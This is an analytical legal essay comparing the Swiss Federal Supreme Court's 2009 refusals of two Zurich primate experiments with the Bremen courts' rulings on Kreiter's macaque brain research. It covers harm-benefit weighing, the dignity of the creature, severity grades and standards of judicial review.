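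The directorate also gave the learning experiment the highest severity grade, 3. The monkeys might go without free access to liquid for 24 hours, and they would spend long periods in the primate chair with their heads fixed, day after day for months. The directorate added that officials had to judge the monkeys' stress much as they would judge human stress, because monkeys are so close to us. It gave the circuits experiment grade 2, as the veterinary office had, but counted the use of 36 monkeys against it.

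The cantonal administrative court rejected the researchers' appeals on 27 March 2008. The judges noted that every expert body had rated the fluid restriction in the learning experiment as at least grade 2. The experts disagreed on whether head fixation, the chair and the concentration the task required raised the total to grade 3. Because they disagreed, the court held that the directorate had acted within its discretion in choosing grade 3. The judges also explained that they did not have to repeat the whole weighing as if they were the first authority to decide the case.

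The researchers took both cases to the Federal Supreme Court in June 2008. The commission could no longer act as a party there, because only cantonal law gave it the right to appeal, but the court accepted its submissions. The Federal Veterinary Office supported the researchers in both cases.

### The learning experiment in the Supreme Court

The judges took the facts from the cantonal court and reviewed only the law. The researchers argued that the veterinary office had visited many experiments and knew the burden on the animals better than the commission did, but the judges refused to consider this because the researchers could have raised it earlier.

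The judges also gave the commission's opinion considerable weight. Because the commission was an independent expert body, an authority could depart from its recommendation only for good reasons, and the judges reviewed the weighing of interests with some restraint.

Under the 1981 ordinance, an authority had to refuse a permit if a method without animals would do, if the experiment served none of the recognised purposes, or if it tested a product about which enough was already known. The learning case depended on the remaining ground for refusal, that an experiment's benefits did not justify the harm to the animals.

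The researchers objected that the cantonal court had counted the later clinical use of their results. Their own application weakened this objection, because its stated aims were to learn how the visual system improves with practice and to use that knowledge later for better rehabilitation after strokes. The larger research programme was also clearly aimed at clinical use. The two favourable experts had pointed out that only humans and monkeys show this special form of perceptual learning, so the results would carry over to people. The judges concluded that the cantonal court could count clinical use, and that doing so partly favoured the researchers.

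They then ranked the purposes that the ordinance recognises, placing the protection of human life and health above the understanding of basic life processes. An experiment expected to yield only rudimentary knowledge about human health therefore ranks below one expected to yield more, but above one that has no connection with health.

The favourable experts had called the learning experiment "of some importance" and expected a "considerable" gain in knowledge. The judges accepted both assessments but found the clinical benefit extremely uncertain, as the researchers themselves had acknowledged. They wrote that, on the whole, the expected knowledge carried less weight, and in the final comparison they called its benefit relatively low.

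The weakest step in the judgment is its treatment of uncertain clinical use. If clinical use counts in the researchers' favour, an uncertain prospect of it should add a little weight, but it should not reduce the weight of a considerable gain in basic knowledge. The reasoning works only together with the court's ranking, which gives basic knowledge less weight to begin with, and a doubtful prospect of helping stroke patients adds little to that. Although the judges did not require a clinical use, the researchers therefore had a point when they complained of a stricter standard for basic research.

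The ordinance mentioned only pain, suffering and harm as burdens on an animal. The Animal Protection Act of 1978 also covered severe anxiety and considerable impairment of an animal's general well-being, and the judges read these into the ordinance because the government could not narrow what parliament had decided. Months of sitting in a chair with their heads fixed in place could therefore count as a burden on the monkeys even if it caused no pain.

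The cantonal court had accepted grade 3 but added that even grade 2 would not automatically tip the balance towards research. The Supreme Court saw no reason to question this and worked with "grade 3, possibly 2", without deciding for itself which grade was right.

The judges held that a relatively low benefit and a high burden did not settle the matter. The grades are not numbers, so no authority can subtract one side from the other. The judges instead used a sliding rule, under which the weightier one interest is and the lighter the other, the more clearly the experiment is proportionate or disproportionate. They decided the case on the monkeys' closeness to humans.

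The judges relied on several provisions to give legal weight to an animal's closeness to humans. The 1978 Act protected vertebrates in general, but invertebrates only where the government had expressly extended protection to them, and the rules on experiments also took account of an animal's level of development. The judges concluded that the closer an animal is to humans in its genes and senses, the more its burden counts. The concept of the dignity of the creature also supported this conclusion.

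The judges found nothing comparable to add on the researchers' side. They counted only the knowledge from the specific experiment, not from the wider research programme. The court concluded that because of the monkeys' very special closeness to humans, the experiment would cause them disproportionate suffering. It dismissed the appeal and charged the researchers 10,000 francs in court costs.

The argument depends heavily on the monkeys' closeness to humans, which arguably enters it twice. The Health Directorate had already used this closeness to conclude that the monkeys' stress resembled human stress, which helped to produce the grade 3 rating. The judges then used it again to give that burden more weight. This is defensible, since how much an animal suffers is a different question from how much its suffering matters, but the judges did not separate the two.

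Macaques' resemblance to humans also helps the researchers' case, because it makes the animals useful for studying human vision. The judges relied on that resemblance when they accepted that the results could apply to people, but they gave it little weight in the researchers' favor because the clinical use remained so uncertain.

The official excerpt of the Bundesgericht's ruling, *BGE 135 II 405* (2009), ends with the conclusion that the suffering was disproportionate. In the full judgment, the judges also rejected the researchers' claim that the court was banning every primate experiment of severity 2 or 3. They answered that each case depends on how the interests involved weigh against each other.

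The researchers had also argued that parliament did not want such a ban. They cited a proposal by Maya Graf, a member of parliament, to prohibit burdensome experiments on great apes and all experiments of grade 2 or 3 on other primates. A committee of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, had rejected it by 12 votes to 8. The judges replied that a committee is not the legislature. The committee had also pointed to the Zurich dispute as an example of how authorities could already prohibit individual experiments.

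### Where the circuits judgment differs

The same five judges decided the circuits case on the same day in Bundesgericht's *2C_422/2008* (2009), published in the official reports as BGE 135 II 384. The researchers hoped that comparing rats, cats and rhesus monkeys would lead towards a single theory of how the neocortex is organised. Much of the court's reasoning is the same in both rulings, including the passages on equal rank, the ranking of purposes and closeness to humans.

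The burden was lower and less controversial. The veterinary office, the Health Directorate and, in principle, the commission all put it at grade 2.

In the learning case, the judges accepted that the basic knowledge would be considerable and doubted only its clinical use. In the circuits case, they doubted that even the basic knowledge would come in the foreseeable future. The outside experts agreed that a first comprehensive theory of the neocortex would be fundamentally important, but they expected it to take several further steps. The researchers had written in June 2006 that the problem was very large and that they could not solve it in three years. The judges therefore rated the expected gain as "extremely uncertain" and hence low, and considered any clinical use even more distant.

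The researchers objected that their work needed only to be reasonably likely to lead to such a theory in the long run. They argued that permits were limited to three years only so that authorities could periodically check whether a project was still on course. The judges answered that reaching the theory would take countless further animal experiments. An authority that counted the theory in full would weigh the benefit of many experiments against the suffering from one, which would distort the comparison.

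The comparison should cover the same experiments on both sides, but that does not mean one step towards a distant theory is worth little. The researchers would presumably have had comparative data on the three species within the three years, and the judges might have asked what those data were worth on their own. They wrote only that the knowledge hoped for from the experiment itself should count, and then focused on how far away the theory was. Basic research often advances in small steps towards a remote goal, so measuring value this way disadvantages it more than ranking purposes alone does.

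The judges also considered the large number of primates, which had not been a factor in the learning case. The researchers had asked for 36 monkeys, nine times as many as in the learning experiment. The judges found that this number, together with the animals' closeness to humans and their dignity, outweighed a benefit they considered low.

For scientists, the circuits ruling is the more worrying of the two because it did not depend on severe suffering. A moderate burden was enough, since the animals were primates and the research goal was far off.

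### The dignity of the creature

The dignity of the creature entered the Swiss Constitution through a vote on gene technology. Stephan Häsler (2007), then deputy director of the Federal Veterinary Office, traces it in his talk *Tierschutzgesetz und Würde der Kreatur* to a 1987 popular initiative against the abuse of reproductive and gene technology in humans. The government answered with a counter-proposal that also protected the natural environment, and parliament extended this to animals, plants and other organisms.

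A parliamentary committee then discussed a much stronger text, which would have guaranteed the dignity of the creature and given animals and plants a claim to the integrity of their species. The version that voters accepted on 17 May 1992 requires the federal government only to "take account of" this dignity when it regulates the handling of genetic material. The lawyer Dagmar Richter reports in *Die Würde der Kreatur* (2007) that about three quarters of voters and every canton except Valais supported it. The provision is now Article 120(2).

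The idea is older than the gene-technology debate. Richter reports that the Swiss credit the term to Lauritz Smith, a Danish philosopher and theologian who wrote in 1789 that every animal exists first of all for its own sake. Smith accepted that people may kill animals for a greater good, such as food, but not out of idle curiosity. Richter sees an early form of the modern weighing of interests in Smith's work.

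The term has a closer forerunner in the 1980 constitution of the canton of Aargau, which guarantees freedom of research and adds that "Teaching and research must respect the dignity of the creature." The first Swiss constitutional text on the subject therefore concerned scientists in general, not gene technology in particular.

The federal provision came with no official explanation because parliament added the phrase after the government had written its report. The parliamentary minutes show that members meant an individual creature's inherent worth. Häsler stresses that, unlike human dignity, this worth is not absolute. Under the Gene Technology Act of 2003, dignity is violated when someone considerably impairs a species' characteristics or way of life without an overriding interest. The act lists the growth of knowledge among the interests that can justify such impairment.

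The new Animal Protection Act, which parliament passed in December 2005 and which took effect in 2008, brought dignity into the law on animal experiments. Protecting animals' dignity is one of the Act's stated aims, and the section on experiments also refers to it. A person violates an animal's dignity by imposing a burden on it that no overriding interest justifies. Häsler noted that the Act lists burdens but does not say which human interests can outweigh them.

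The Zurich judges did not apply this Act, which came into force while the cases were before them. It had no transitional rules, so the law in force at the time of the original decisions applied unless there were compelling reasons to use the new one. The judges found none, because according to the government's report to parliament the new Act did not tighten the rules on experiments. The Act of 1978, which they applied instead, did not expressly recognise animal dignity, although it already implied to some extent that animals deserve protection for their own sake.

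The judges therefore relied directly on the Constitution. They reasoned that Article 120 requires the legislature to take account of the dignity of the creature, which is possible only if that dignity exists. They concluded that creatures have dignity outside gene technology too, and that authorities must consider it when they interpret vague statutory terms such as "indispensable".

The argument from existence is weak on its own, because animals could have dignity without the Constitution requiring officials to consider it in every field. But the legislative history supports the judges' conclusion. According to Häsler, the committee of the Council of States, the smaller chamber of parliament, had already decided while working on the Gene Technology Act that dignity was a general constitutional principle that affected animal protection law.

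The judges wrote that the dignity of the creature cannot and may not be equated with human dignity, but that it requires people to think about and value other living beings as they do humans, at least in a certain respect. The University of Zurich's *What do the Courts say?*, an English summary of the ruling, quotes this sentence in full but puts it under a heading that omits the qualification.

### Would the rulings have stood without dignity?

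They probably would. The judges based the legal importance of closeness to humans mainly on ordinary animal protection law, which already ranked animals by their level of development. When they concluded that the learning experiment was disproportionate, they gave only that closeness as the reason. Sprecher also thinks that closeness played a large and perhaps decisive part.

As the Supreme Court described their decisions, the Health Directorate and the cantonal court relied on uncertain benefits, the severity grade and the special position of primates, and did not cite dignity. The Supreme Court only had to decide whether that weighing broke federal law, and it reviewed the weighing with some restraint. It would probably have upheld the result even if Article 120 had never mentioned the dignity of the creature.

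Dignity may have made the difference, because the judges expressly said that the grades did not settle the matter. They needed a further reason, and dignity gave the argument from closeness a constitutional basis. Dignity may also have mattered earlier, since the commission named it among its grounds for refusal and might never have challenged the permits without it. The rulings do not show whether dignity made the difference.

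### The universities' objections

ETH president Ralph Eichler and Heini Murer, a vice-rector of the University of Zurich, responded before the court had published its reasons. They feared for Zurich's standing as a research location. According to the NZZ, they argued that such a strict permit practice amounted to a de facto ban on using primates in basic research, because authorities would approve only experiments whose practical benefit was recognisable from the start. They also warned that Switzerland was taking a problematic path of its own and would suffer a massive competitive disadvantage.

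Klaus Peter Rippe, the ethicist who chaired the commission, replied that the ruling did not exclude monkey experiments in basic research and that the commission would examine each case more carefully. He admitted that the expected benefit is harder to establish for basic research than for applied research, but he thought that in both, the more likely the benefit, the more easily it justifies a burden.

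"De facto ban" overstates the law, since the judges denied any general ban and did not require immediate clinical use. It was more plausible as a prediction about invasive work on monkeys. A basic research project starts with less weight under the court's ranking, its burden counts for more because the animals are primates, and a distant theory counts for little. The universities worried about what research could still be approved once all three applied together, and Rippe's general rule did not address that. Later applications in Zurich would show how much was still possible.

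A later ruling by the cantonal administrative court, on zebra finch experiments in 2022, was friendlier to researchers in tone. The University of Zurich summarises this ruling too. The judges pointed out that basic research can have great benefits that become apparent only over time. Authorities may take researchers' expectations into account if there is scientific support for them, and more concrete expectations count for more. But the judges kept to the principle that only the benefit of the individual experiment counts.

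Within a year, the European Union made a harm-benefit analysis compulsory in all its member states, which made the claim that Switzerland was acting alone look weaker. The universities could still argue that other countries would apply the test less strictly, and German judges later declined to follow the Swiss ruling.

The neurophysiologist Eric Rouiller, who worked with monkeys at the University of Fribourg, called the rulings a Pyrrhic victory for animal protection, arguing that the experiments would simply move to countries with much lower standards. This is a serious concern for anyone who cares about total suffering, but a court can make little use of it in deciding whether an experiment in Zurich is proportionate. The only move Sprecher records was to Göttingen, in Germany, where the law also requires a weighing.

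About 30 per cent of Swiss primate experiments in 2008 were basic research, and industry used most of the 345 primates, especially to develop drugs. Sprecher asks whether a general reference to better medicines will still be enough to justify industry's experiments, given that half to three quarters of late-stage clinical trials fail. If closeness to humans makes a monkey's suffering count for more in a university laboratory, it does so in a drug company's laboratory too. The equal-weight principle would require the authorities to ask the company, as well as the university, how likely the particular experiment is to help anyone.

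## The case against licensing these experiments at all

The Zurich judges weighed two particular projects and denied that they were banning anything. Many opponents of the Bremen experiments, however, want authorities to stop licensing invasive brain research on monkeys altogether. Some of them accept weighing harm against benefit, but argue that years of harm to a close relative of humans will always outweigh basic knowledge of uncertain use. Others think that no benefit, however large, entitles people to use a monkey in this way. New evidence about the animals or the research could change the first conclusion but not the second, which doesn't depend on the size of the benefit.

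### The refusal of November 2023

Bremen's health authority weighed the burden on the monkeys against the expected knowledge and benefit. It rated the burden as severe to very severe and the knowledge and benefit as low (Verwaltungsgericht Bremen 2024, order of 17 April). The judges later found the expert reports behind the burden rating inadequate. They accepted the authority's claim that it could examine every permit condition in full, because parliament had changed the Act in 2021.

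The officials thought the lack of a direct replacement for Kreiter's method was little indication of how valuable his results would be. They argued that findings from animals are hard to transfer to people, so the experiments would add only a little to what researchers could learn in other ways. But in 2009 the same authority had called his research considerably important.

The officials also set a stricter standard for basic research, requiring that it be likely to produce a clinical use in the near future. If a project had already run for a long time, they would accept even a moderate burden on the animals only if the clinical literature showed that its results had entered clinical studies or helped develop new therapies. Kreiter had held permits since 1998. The authority added in a public statement, quoted by the German Animal Welfare Federation in *A strong signal for animal welfare and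 modern science*, that severe suffering might distort the results. The officials again cited society's growing rejection of animal experiments, although the judges had ruled out that argument in 2010.

The demand for a track record has some appeal, because if a researcher can always point to a future benefit, disappointing results will never count against the project. But clinical studies often draw on the work of many laboratories, and it can be hard to say which of them a therapy depended on. The authority's rule would also have treated an established project more harshly than a new one that had not yet produced anything.

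The judges found no fixed time limit for clinical use in the Animal Welfare Act or the EU directive, and held that imposing one replaced the case-by-case analysis that the law requires. Practical value remains relevant under their ruling, because animal experiments purely for the sake of knowledge are still unlawful. An authority may therefore ask what a long-running project has found so far and how far off any use is.

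Very little basic research, in Bremen or elsewhere, could have met the authority's standard of a likely clinical use in the near future. The standard was not specific to monkeys, so an authority that applied it consistently would also have had to refuse many experiments on mice.

### The refusal of May 2025

When the health senator rejected Kreiter's objection on 21 May 2025, her department had a new expert report on the value of his research. The report rated the project's importance as low to medium at most, and described the 2011 report, which had called the project outstanding, as unconvincing and out of date. According to the new report, researchers could study epilepsy better in model brains, and Kreiter was unlikely to achieve significant results before he retired.

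The argument about retirement could not be used to refuse a younger scientist with the same project. The department also argued more generally in court, as Verwaltungsgericht Bremen reported in March 2026. It accused Kreiter of assuming that basic research takes priority over animal protection, and maintained that the legislature generally gives animal protection more weight. This is hard to reconcile with the equal rank of the two, which the Bremen judges had recognised since 2010.

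Both refusals also relied on section 25 of the German ordinance on laboratory animals, the closest thing in German law to a fixed limit on suffering. It requires experiments that cause considerable suffering to be of outstanding importance. If that suffering lasts and nobody can relieve it, the experiment is forbidden without a special permit.

The dispute was over the word "considerable". Following a legal commentary, the authority took it to cover all suffering that was more than trivial, including moderate suffering. On that reading, the authority could have refused the permit even if it had lost the argument about whether the burden was severe.

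The judges rejected this reading in March 2026. The ban in section 25 implements an article of the EU directive that applies to severe pain, suffering or fear that is likely to last and cannot be relieved. Moderate suffering can put an experiment in the severe class if it lasts long enough, but the article does not forbid such experiments. The judges gave "considerable" the same meaning in both parts of section 25 because the ban refers back to the rule on outstanding importance. They also doubted the authority's comparison with the criminal offence of cruelty to animals, because the Federal Court of Justice had equated "considerable" there with words such as "serious" and "weighty".

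In the earlier proceedings, the authority had also argued that an enclosure with two square metres of floor space and a height of 1.8 metres could not reproduce a macaque's natural habitat. The judges doubted that Kreiter had to do more than the legal minimum. The directive requires that laboratory animals always have clean water but allows exceptions for scientific reasons. The judges held that officials could not use the housing rules to refuse fluid control if the weighing of harm and benefit had already justified it. Each of these rules would have stopped the experiments without a full comparison of harm and benefit, and the judges kept sending the authority back to that comparison.

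### What Bremen's parties asked for

Opposition in Bremen's state parliament began before the experiments did. The Greens introduced *Keine wissenschaftlichen Experimente an Primaten an bremischen Hochschulen* ("No scientific experiments on primates at Bremen's universities") in April 1997, the year Kreiter began his research there and 13 months before his first permit. They wanted parliament to oppose such experiments and expected the universities to keep limiting animal experiments as far as possible. Ten years later, parliament voted to end the work.

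In September 2021, PETA Deutschland, an animal rights organisation that says it has more than 1.5 million members and supporters, sent the health senator an open letter asking her to refuse to extend the permit. On 17 November, 13 days before the permit expired, the Left Party, the Greens and the Social Democrats tabled a motion in the Bremische Bürgerschaft, the state parliament, titled *Primatenversuche an der Universität Bremen neu bewerten*.

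The three parties based their case on the principle that the scientific and medical benefit must be greater when procedures are more invasive, cause more suffering or use species closer to humans. The Swiss judges had reasoned in much the same way in 2009. The parties also argued that science had moved on from such experiments, since the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen had stopped its primate experiments in 2015 and researchers in Bochum had been studying Alzheimer's disease in organoids, small brain-like structures grown from stem cells, since 2019.

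This evidence shows that some laboratories can manage without monkeys, but not that they can answer the same questions. The parties conceded that imaging does not resolve single nerve cells. They also described magnetic resonance imaging as a method that uses electrodes on the outside of the head, apparently confusing it with electroencephalography. Their better argument was that a combination of other methods might produce more useful knowledge overall, even if it could not replace these recordings.

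The motion asked the state government to take account of the changes in law and science, give the animals' suffering appropriate weight, and consider critically whether past and expected results still justified invasive experiments on primates. It did not call for a ban, and its requests fit within federal law far better than the 2007 decision to end the experiments by a set date.

### A limit that no benefit can lift

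The philosopher Tom Regan made the best-known argument against weighing harm to animals against the benefits of research in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He held that an animal with beliefs, desires, memories and a welfare of its own is the "subject of a life", and that all such beings have equal inherent value, whatever their intelligence or usefulness to others. He concluded that nobody may harm one of them merely to produce better results overall, and that harmful animal research should be abolished rather than improved. Macaques clearly meet his criterion, but so do rats, so his conclusion extends well beyond primates.

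People already accept a limit of this kind for human beings. An expert commissioned by the Bremen authority explained that researchers could technically do experiments like Kreiter's on people. They do not, because ethics confines invasive recording to the treatment of seriously ill patients, whose clinical needs determine what is done. No committee would let a laboratory open a healthy person's skull without consent, however important the expected findings. Regan asks why a monkey's interests should be weighed against such findings when a person's are not. The ability to reason or consent cannot be the whole explanation, since infants lack both and still have full protection.

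The philosopher Carl Cohen argued against animal rights in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1986, claiming that rights belong to beings of a kind that can make moral claims on one another and recognise duties. He held that infants and people with severe disabilities belong to that kind and monkeys do not. His critics object that he judges an individual by what other members of its species can do. The disagreement is about where rights come from, so studies of macaques' stress levels cannot resolve it.

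Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation*, also defends animals but does not accept Regan's limit. He judges actions by their consequences and gives equal consideration to equal interests, whatever the species. This is a demanding standard, but it still allows an experiment's harms to be weighed against its benefits. In a 2006 BBC documentary, he conceded that an experiment on monkeys could be justifiable if it helped tens of thousands of patients with Parkinson's disease.

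Supporters of a fixed limit can point to how great apes are treated. Vanessa Gerritsen and Gieri Bolliger of Tier im Recht, a Swiss foundation that campaigns for animals through the law, wrote in the magazine Welt der Tiere (2016) that no one in Switzerland had experimented on great apes for many years. No statute expressly forbids it, but the government considers a permit unthinkable, and the two lawyers infer that even urgently needed therapies would not justify experiments on chimpanzees or gorillas. Germany has not used great apes in experiments since 1991, according to the three Bremen parties, and the EU directive allows their use only in rare exceptions.

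This example is weaker than it looks. According to Gerritsen and Bolliger themselves, the Swiss government considers a permit unthinkable *because of* the weighing of interests. A government can think benefits matter and still believe that no realistic benefit would ever be large enough. The EU's limit also has exceptions, so it is not absolute.

Gerritsen and Bolliger do not claim that the same limit already protects macaques. They argue that harming a macaque may seem less objectionable than harming a chimpanzee because macaques resemble humans less, but that this also makes the macaque's brain less useful for understanding the human one and so reduces the expected benefit. However, usefulness also depends on the research question. A macaque may be similar enough for a question about the visual cortex even if it would be a poor model for language.

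They add that the dignity of the creature belongs equally to a chimpanzee, a rhesus monkey and a mouse, and should count far more than an animal's resemblance to humans. Swiss law does not treat that dignity as absolute, so this is an argument for stricter weighing. In October 2006 the Green politician Maya Graf came closer to a fixed rule by proposing the ban that the Zurich researchers later cited in court. The following year she told an animal protection conference that the recent revision of the Animal Protection Act had brought no improvement for primates.

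Ärzte gegen Tierversuche ("Doctors Against Animal Experiments"), a German association that wants to abolish all animal experiments, objects to them on ethical and scientific grounds. It argues that the lack of an alternative method cannot justify an experiment, because there is also no alternative way to find out how far a frog can jump without its legs. This crude example matches the legal distinction between instrumental and final indispensability. The association also objects to the term "alternative method" because it implies that animal experiments are sensible in principle and only need replacing.

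### How Swiss voters answered in 2022

On 13 February 2022, the Swiss voted on both animal rights and a ban on experiments. The ban, proposed by a national popular initiative, would have covered all experiments on animals and people, as well as the import of new products developed with them. Voters rejected it by 79.1 to 20.9 per cent, and no canton accepted it.

On the same day, about 74.7 per cent of voters in the canton of Basel-Stadt rejected an initiative to give non-human primates a right to life and to physical and mental integrity under the cantonal constitution. In 2020, the Federal Supreme Court had allowed the vote after opponents claimed that the proposal violated federal law. The judges explained that the rights would bind only cantonal and municipal bodies, so they would not directly apply to private companies or to Basel's privately run zoo.

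These results are strong evidence that most Swiss voters did not want to abolish animal experiments. They are much weaker evidence of what voters thought about brain research on monkeys. Someone who wanted to end the Zurich experiments could have voted against the national initiative because of its effect on medicines, and the Basel proposal would have protected primates from far more than experiments. Bremen has never held such a vote. When the German Animal Welfare Federation published a call for the University of Bremen to accept "the will of the population", it was relying on protests and the decisions of elected politicians.

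### Who may impose a ban

Research organisations objected above all to the clinical standard in the 2023 refusal. In EARA's *scientific concerns over Bremen state ruling*, the European Animal Research Association called the decision ideological and noted that both the EU directive and the German Act recognise basic research as a legitimate purpose. Germany's main science organisations were concerned that authorities were misunderstanding the role of basic research in individual permit decisions, and gave Bremen as their example (Allianz der Wissenschaftsorganisationen, 2024).

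These replies work well against a rule that would exclude nearly all basic research, but they do not show that this project deserved a permit. The authority had never disputed that the project's purpose was lawful, and a project with a lawful purpose can still fail the weighing.

The larger objection is that an official who refused every application on principle would be applying a rule that neither the EU legislature nor the German parliament had made. The EU legislature knew that primates raise special ethical problems and chose to regulate their use. It has also phased out the supply of wild-caught animals because capture causes them great distress. The German parliament returned to the subject in 2021, after the European Commission had complained about how Germany applied the directive, but it did not ban the experiments.

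The Bremen judges applied similar reasoning to an expert who worked for an association that seeks to abolish animal experiments. They discounted her report partly because she seemed to disapprove of parliament's basic decision to allow such experiments. Someone who rejects the weighing therefore has little influence in the permit procedure. The German Animal Welfare Federation had already resigned from the advisory commissions in 2014 because it saw no guarantee that authorities could independently assess whether experiments were indispensable. It has since called a ban on primate experiments overdue and, after the order of April 2024, asked for a nationwide plan to phase out animal testing. This demand is directed at legislators, who the researchers' supporters think should decide the question.

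Even the German parliament might not be able to ban basic research with monkeys. Article 2 of the EU directive lets member states keep stricter protection already in force on 9 November 2010, but it does not provide for new national rules that go further. A ban would probably conflict with the directive, so opponents would first have to persuade the EU to change it. The preamble gives them some support, since it names the full replacement of live animals as the final goal, to be reached as soon as that is scientifically possible.

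## Why the courts reached different results

In a 2010 footnote on the Bremen judgment of that May, Sprecher called the Bremen experiments and the Zurich learning experiment comparable. Judges in both countries held that research and animal protection have equal rank, yet the Zurich researchers lost and Kreiter won. The difference could come from what the constitutions say, how closely the courts check the authorities, or who is allowed to challenge a decision.

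### Does the constitutional wording explain it?

On paper, the German researcher had the stronger right, because parliament cannot restrict it by ordinary statute alone. Under Article 36 of the Swiss Constitution, the state may restrict any basic right if the restriction has a legal basis, serves a public interest, is proportionate and leaves the core of the right intact.

Animals had a stronger legal position in Switzerland, whose constitution has protected them since 1973, than in Germany, whose constitution has done so since 2002. Richter, then at the University of Bremen, compared the two systems in 2007 and thought the Swiss one was better. She argued that Germany's Article 20a protects only the idea of animal protection, not any particular species or individual animal. Lawmakers decide what that protection consists of and can leave invertebrates out of much of it. The Swiss principle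 of the dignity of the creature gives every animal a worth of its own, which officials have to weigh against the human interest on basically the same level.

Richter's example is a court case from 2001, the year before animals entered Article 20a. Organic farmers in Germany tried to stop a plan to buy and kill 400,000 cattle solely to support the European beef market. Because the Basic Law did not protect the cattle, the farmers had to argue that the killing violated *human* dignity. The administrative court in Frankfurt rejected this argument and described the Basic Law as centred on human beings. Richter wrote that under the Swiss model the plan might still have gone ahead, but someone would have had to justify it.

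The German judges weighed the monkeys' interests because the Animal Welfare Act already required them to do so for every experiment. This suggests that the clause does not explain the different outcomes. Richter's criticism is stronger in fields where no statute requires such a weighing.

The Swiss clause did not force the judges to refuse a permit either. Richter reads "take account of" as a duty to have good reasons that outweigh the animal's interest, and she notes that Article 80, on animal protection, does not mention dignity. The French version of Article 120, which is as binding as the other language versions, refers not to dignity but to the "integrity of living organisms" because, as the government's translators later explained, "dignity of the creature" sounded awkward in French.

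German and Swiss law also overlap more than the two constitutions suggest. When the Swiss Bundesgericht argued that the burden on monkeys counts for more because of their closeness to humans, it cited a commentary on the German Animal Welfare Act. The Bremen health authority later relied on a newer edition of the same commentary, but lost on that point.

Germany's strong constitutional right to research helped Kreiter, but mainly indirectly. Because of that right, the Federal Constitutional Court in 1994 limited how far officials could question a scientist's account of a project.

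### Who decides how severe the burden is

In Zurich, the Health Directorate was the last body to decide the severity grade for itself. The two courts that reviewed the case considered only whether grade 3 was permissible, not whether it was correct. The cantonal court accepted grade 3 because the specialists disagreed, and the Federal Supreme Court was bound by the cantonal court's findings of fact.

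Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, by contrast, follows the appeal judgment of 2012 and treats the severity of the burden as a matter of veterinary science that a court must review in full. If the experts disagree, the judges have to find out who is right by visiting the laboratory, as they did in 2010, or by hearing further experts. Expert disagreement, which gave the Zurich authority room to choose, would leave a Bremen authority with a gap in its evidence.

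The difference arose one level below the federal courts, between the cantonal court in Zurich and the courts in Bremen. The two federal courts acted in much the same way: in 2014 the Federal Administrative Court, like its Swiss counterpart, took no evidence about the monkeys.

The Swiss courts have good reason for their restraint, since judges lack the specialist knowledge needed for the weighing. But the canton's veterinary office, which had approved both projects, had that knowledge too, so deferring to expertise did not settle which body the court should follow. In practice the cantonal court sided with whichever body had decided last.

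German courts start from Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, which guarantees effective judicial protection against acts of the state. Full review makes it harder for an authority to win with a weak case file. It is also slow, and judges must rely on experts they may be poorly placed to assess. The dispute over Kreiter's 2008 application ended in 2014, more than two years after the end of the period the application covered.

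Full review also has a limit, which the Federal Constitutional Court set out in 2018 in a case about wind turbines and red kites, a protected bird of prey. It held that if science has no answer to a question, and the judges have clarified as much as they can, they may rely on the authority's plausible assessment. Verwaltungsgericht Bremen cited this decision in March 2026, and could not tell from the reports whether experts lack an accepted method for adding up burdens over a monkey's years in the laboratory. If the main proceedings show that there is no accepted method, the health authority could argue for the kind of deference that the Zurich directorate received.

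### What Germany changed in 2021

Until 2021, German authorities could fully examine the burden on the animals, but could check only whether the claimed importance of the research was plausible. This limit came from the wording of the Act, which required the applicant to have *explained*, with scientific reasons, that the conditions for a permit were met.

Germany had already rewritten the Act in 2013 to implement the EU directive, but it kept those words. *German Animal Welfare Act in breach with Directive 2010/63/EU* blamed the wording of both versions for the outcome in Bremen. The paper overstated what the authorities had lost, but its point about the directive was reasonable. The directive requires authorities to evaluate a project's expected benefits themselves, which is difficult while accepting any plausible claim about those benefits.

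The European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany in 2018 and issued a formal opinion in 2019, the last step before it can take a country to the EU's Court of Justice. Its many complaints about how Germany had implemented the directive included the limited check on applications.

Parliament changed the Act on 18 June 2021 to require that a project be "justified from a scientific or educational point of view", almost the same wording as the directive. The conditions must now actually be met, whereas before it was enough for the applicant to give a good account of them. Verwaltungsgericht Bremen concluded in February 2022 that courts, too, must now review the importance of the research in full, and it has repeated this in each order since.

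| Question | Bremen, under the 2012 judgment | Bremen, since the 2021 reform | Zurich cases, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How important is the research? | Authority and courts check plausibility | Authority and courts examine in full | Supreme Court adopts the experts' assessment and ranks the purpose |
| How heavy is the burden? | Full examination | Full examination | Courts accept the directorate's grade |
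| Does the benefit justify the burden? | Full examination | Full examination | Supreme Court reviews with some restraint |

The reform cannot explain why Kreiter won and the Zurich researchers lost, because both disputes had already ended. If anything, it took away one of Kreiter's advantages. But it did not give the health authority any discretion, and if the authority doubts a project's value, it now needs evidence that can convince a court. In April 2024 the judges found that the authority had refused Kreiter's application without commissioning any expert report on the importance of his research as a whole.

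German and Swiss law also differ on basic research. The Bremen judges found that the German Act does not rank research purposes as Swiss law does, so a German authority cannot give a project less weight at the outset because its purpose is basic research.

### Who could challenge whom

Sprecher reports that the Zurich cases were the first in which anyone in Switzerland had stopped disputed animal experiments through the courts. Cantonal law made this possible by letting the commission appeal. Without that right, the permits of October 2006 would almost certainly have stood, as the institute's earlier ones had. The researchers were bitter about the commission's role, and their NZZ interview in December 2009 ran under a headline that called its conduct arbitrary.

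The Bremen commission has no such right, and it would have had no reason to use one in October 2023, when it recommended approval. The health authority opposed the application.

The right to appeal therefore explains why there was a Zurich case. It explains less about the case's outcome, because by the time the two disputes reached judges, both involved a researcher challenging a refusal. The Swiss Supreme Court would probably never have heard a challenge to an approval, because the commission could not appeal that far and the Federal Veterinary Office supported the researchers.

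The commission's opinion also carried more weight in Zurich, where the courts were unlikely to overturn a directorate decision that agreed with it. In Bremen the authority went against its commission's advice both times, but the judges annulled the first refusal for other reasons.

Judicial restraint makes the administrative procedure matter more. If the directorate had dismissed the commission's appeal and settled on grade 2, the cantonal judges would have had to accept that grade, since they considered the choice between the grades open. They might still have found the experiment disproportionate, but the researchers would have had a lighter burden on the animals to justify and the directorate's support.

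### How the Bremen court dealt with the Zurich ruling

The health authority wanted to use the Zurich ruling in Bremen. In April 2024 the judges declined to apply it there because it concerned a single case, and they left open how similar the two legal systems are. The authority relied on the ruling again in the proceedings that led to the order of March 2026, arguing that it was at least an indication that Kreiter's monkeys suffer severely.

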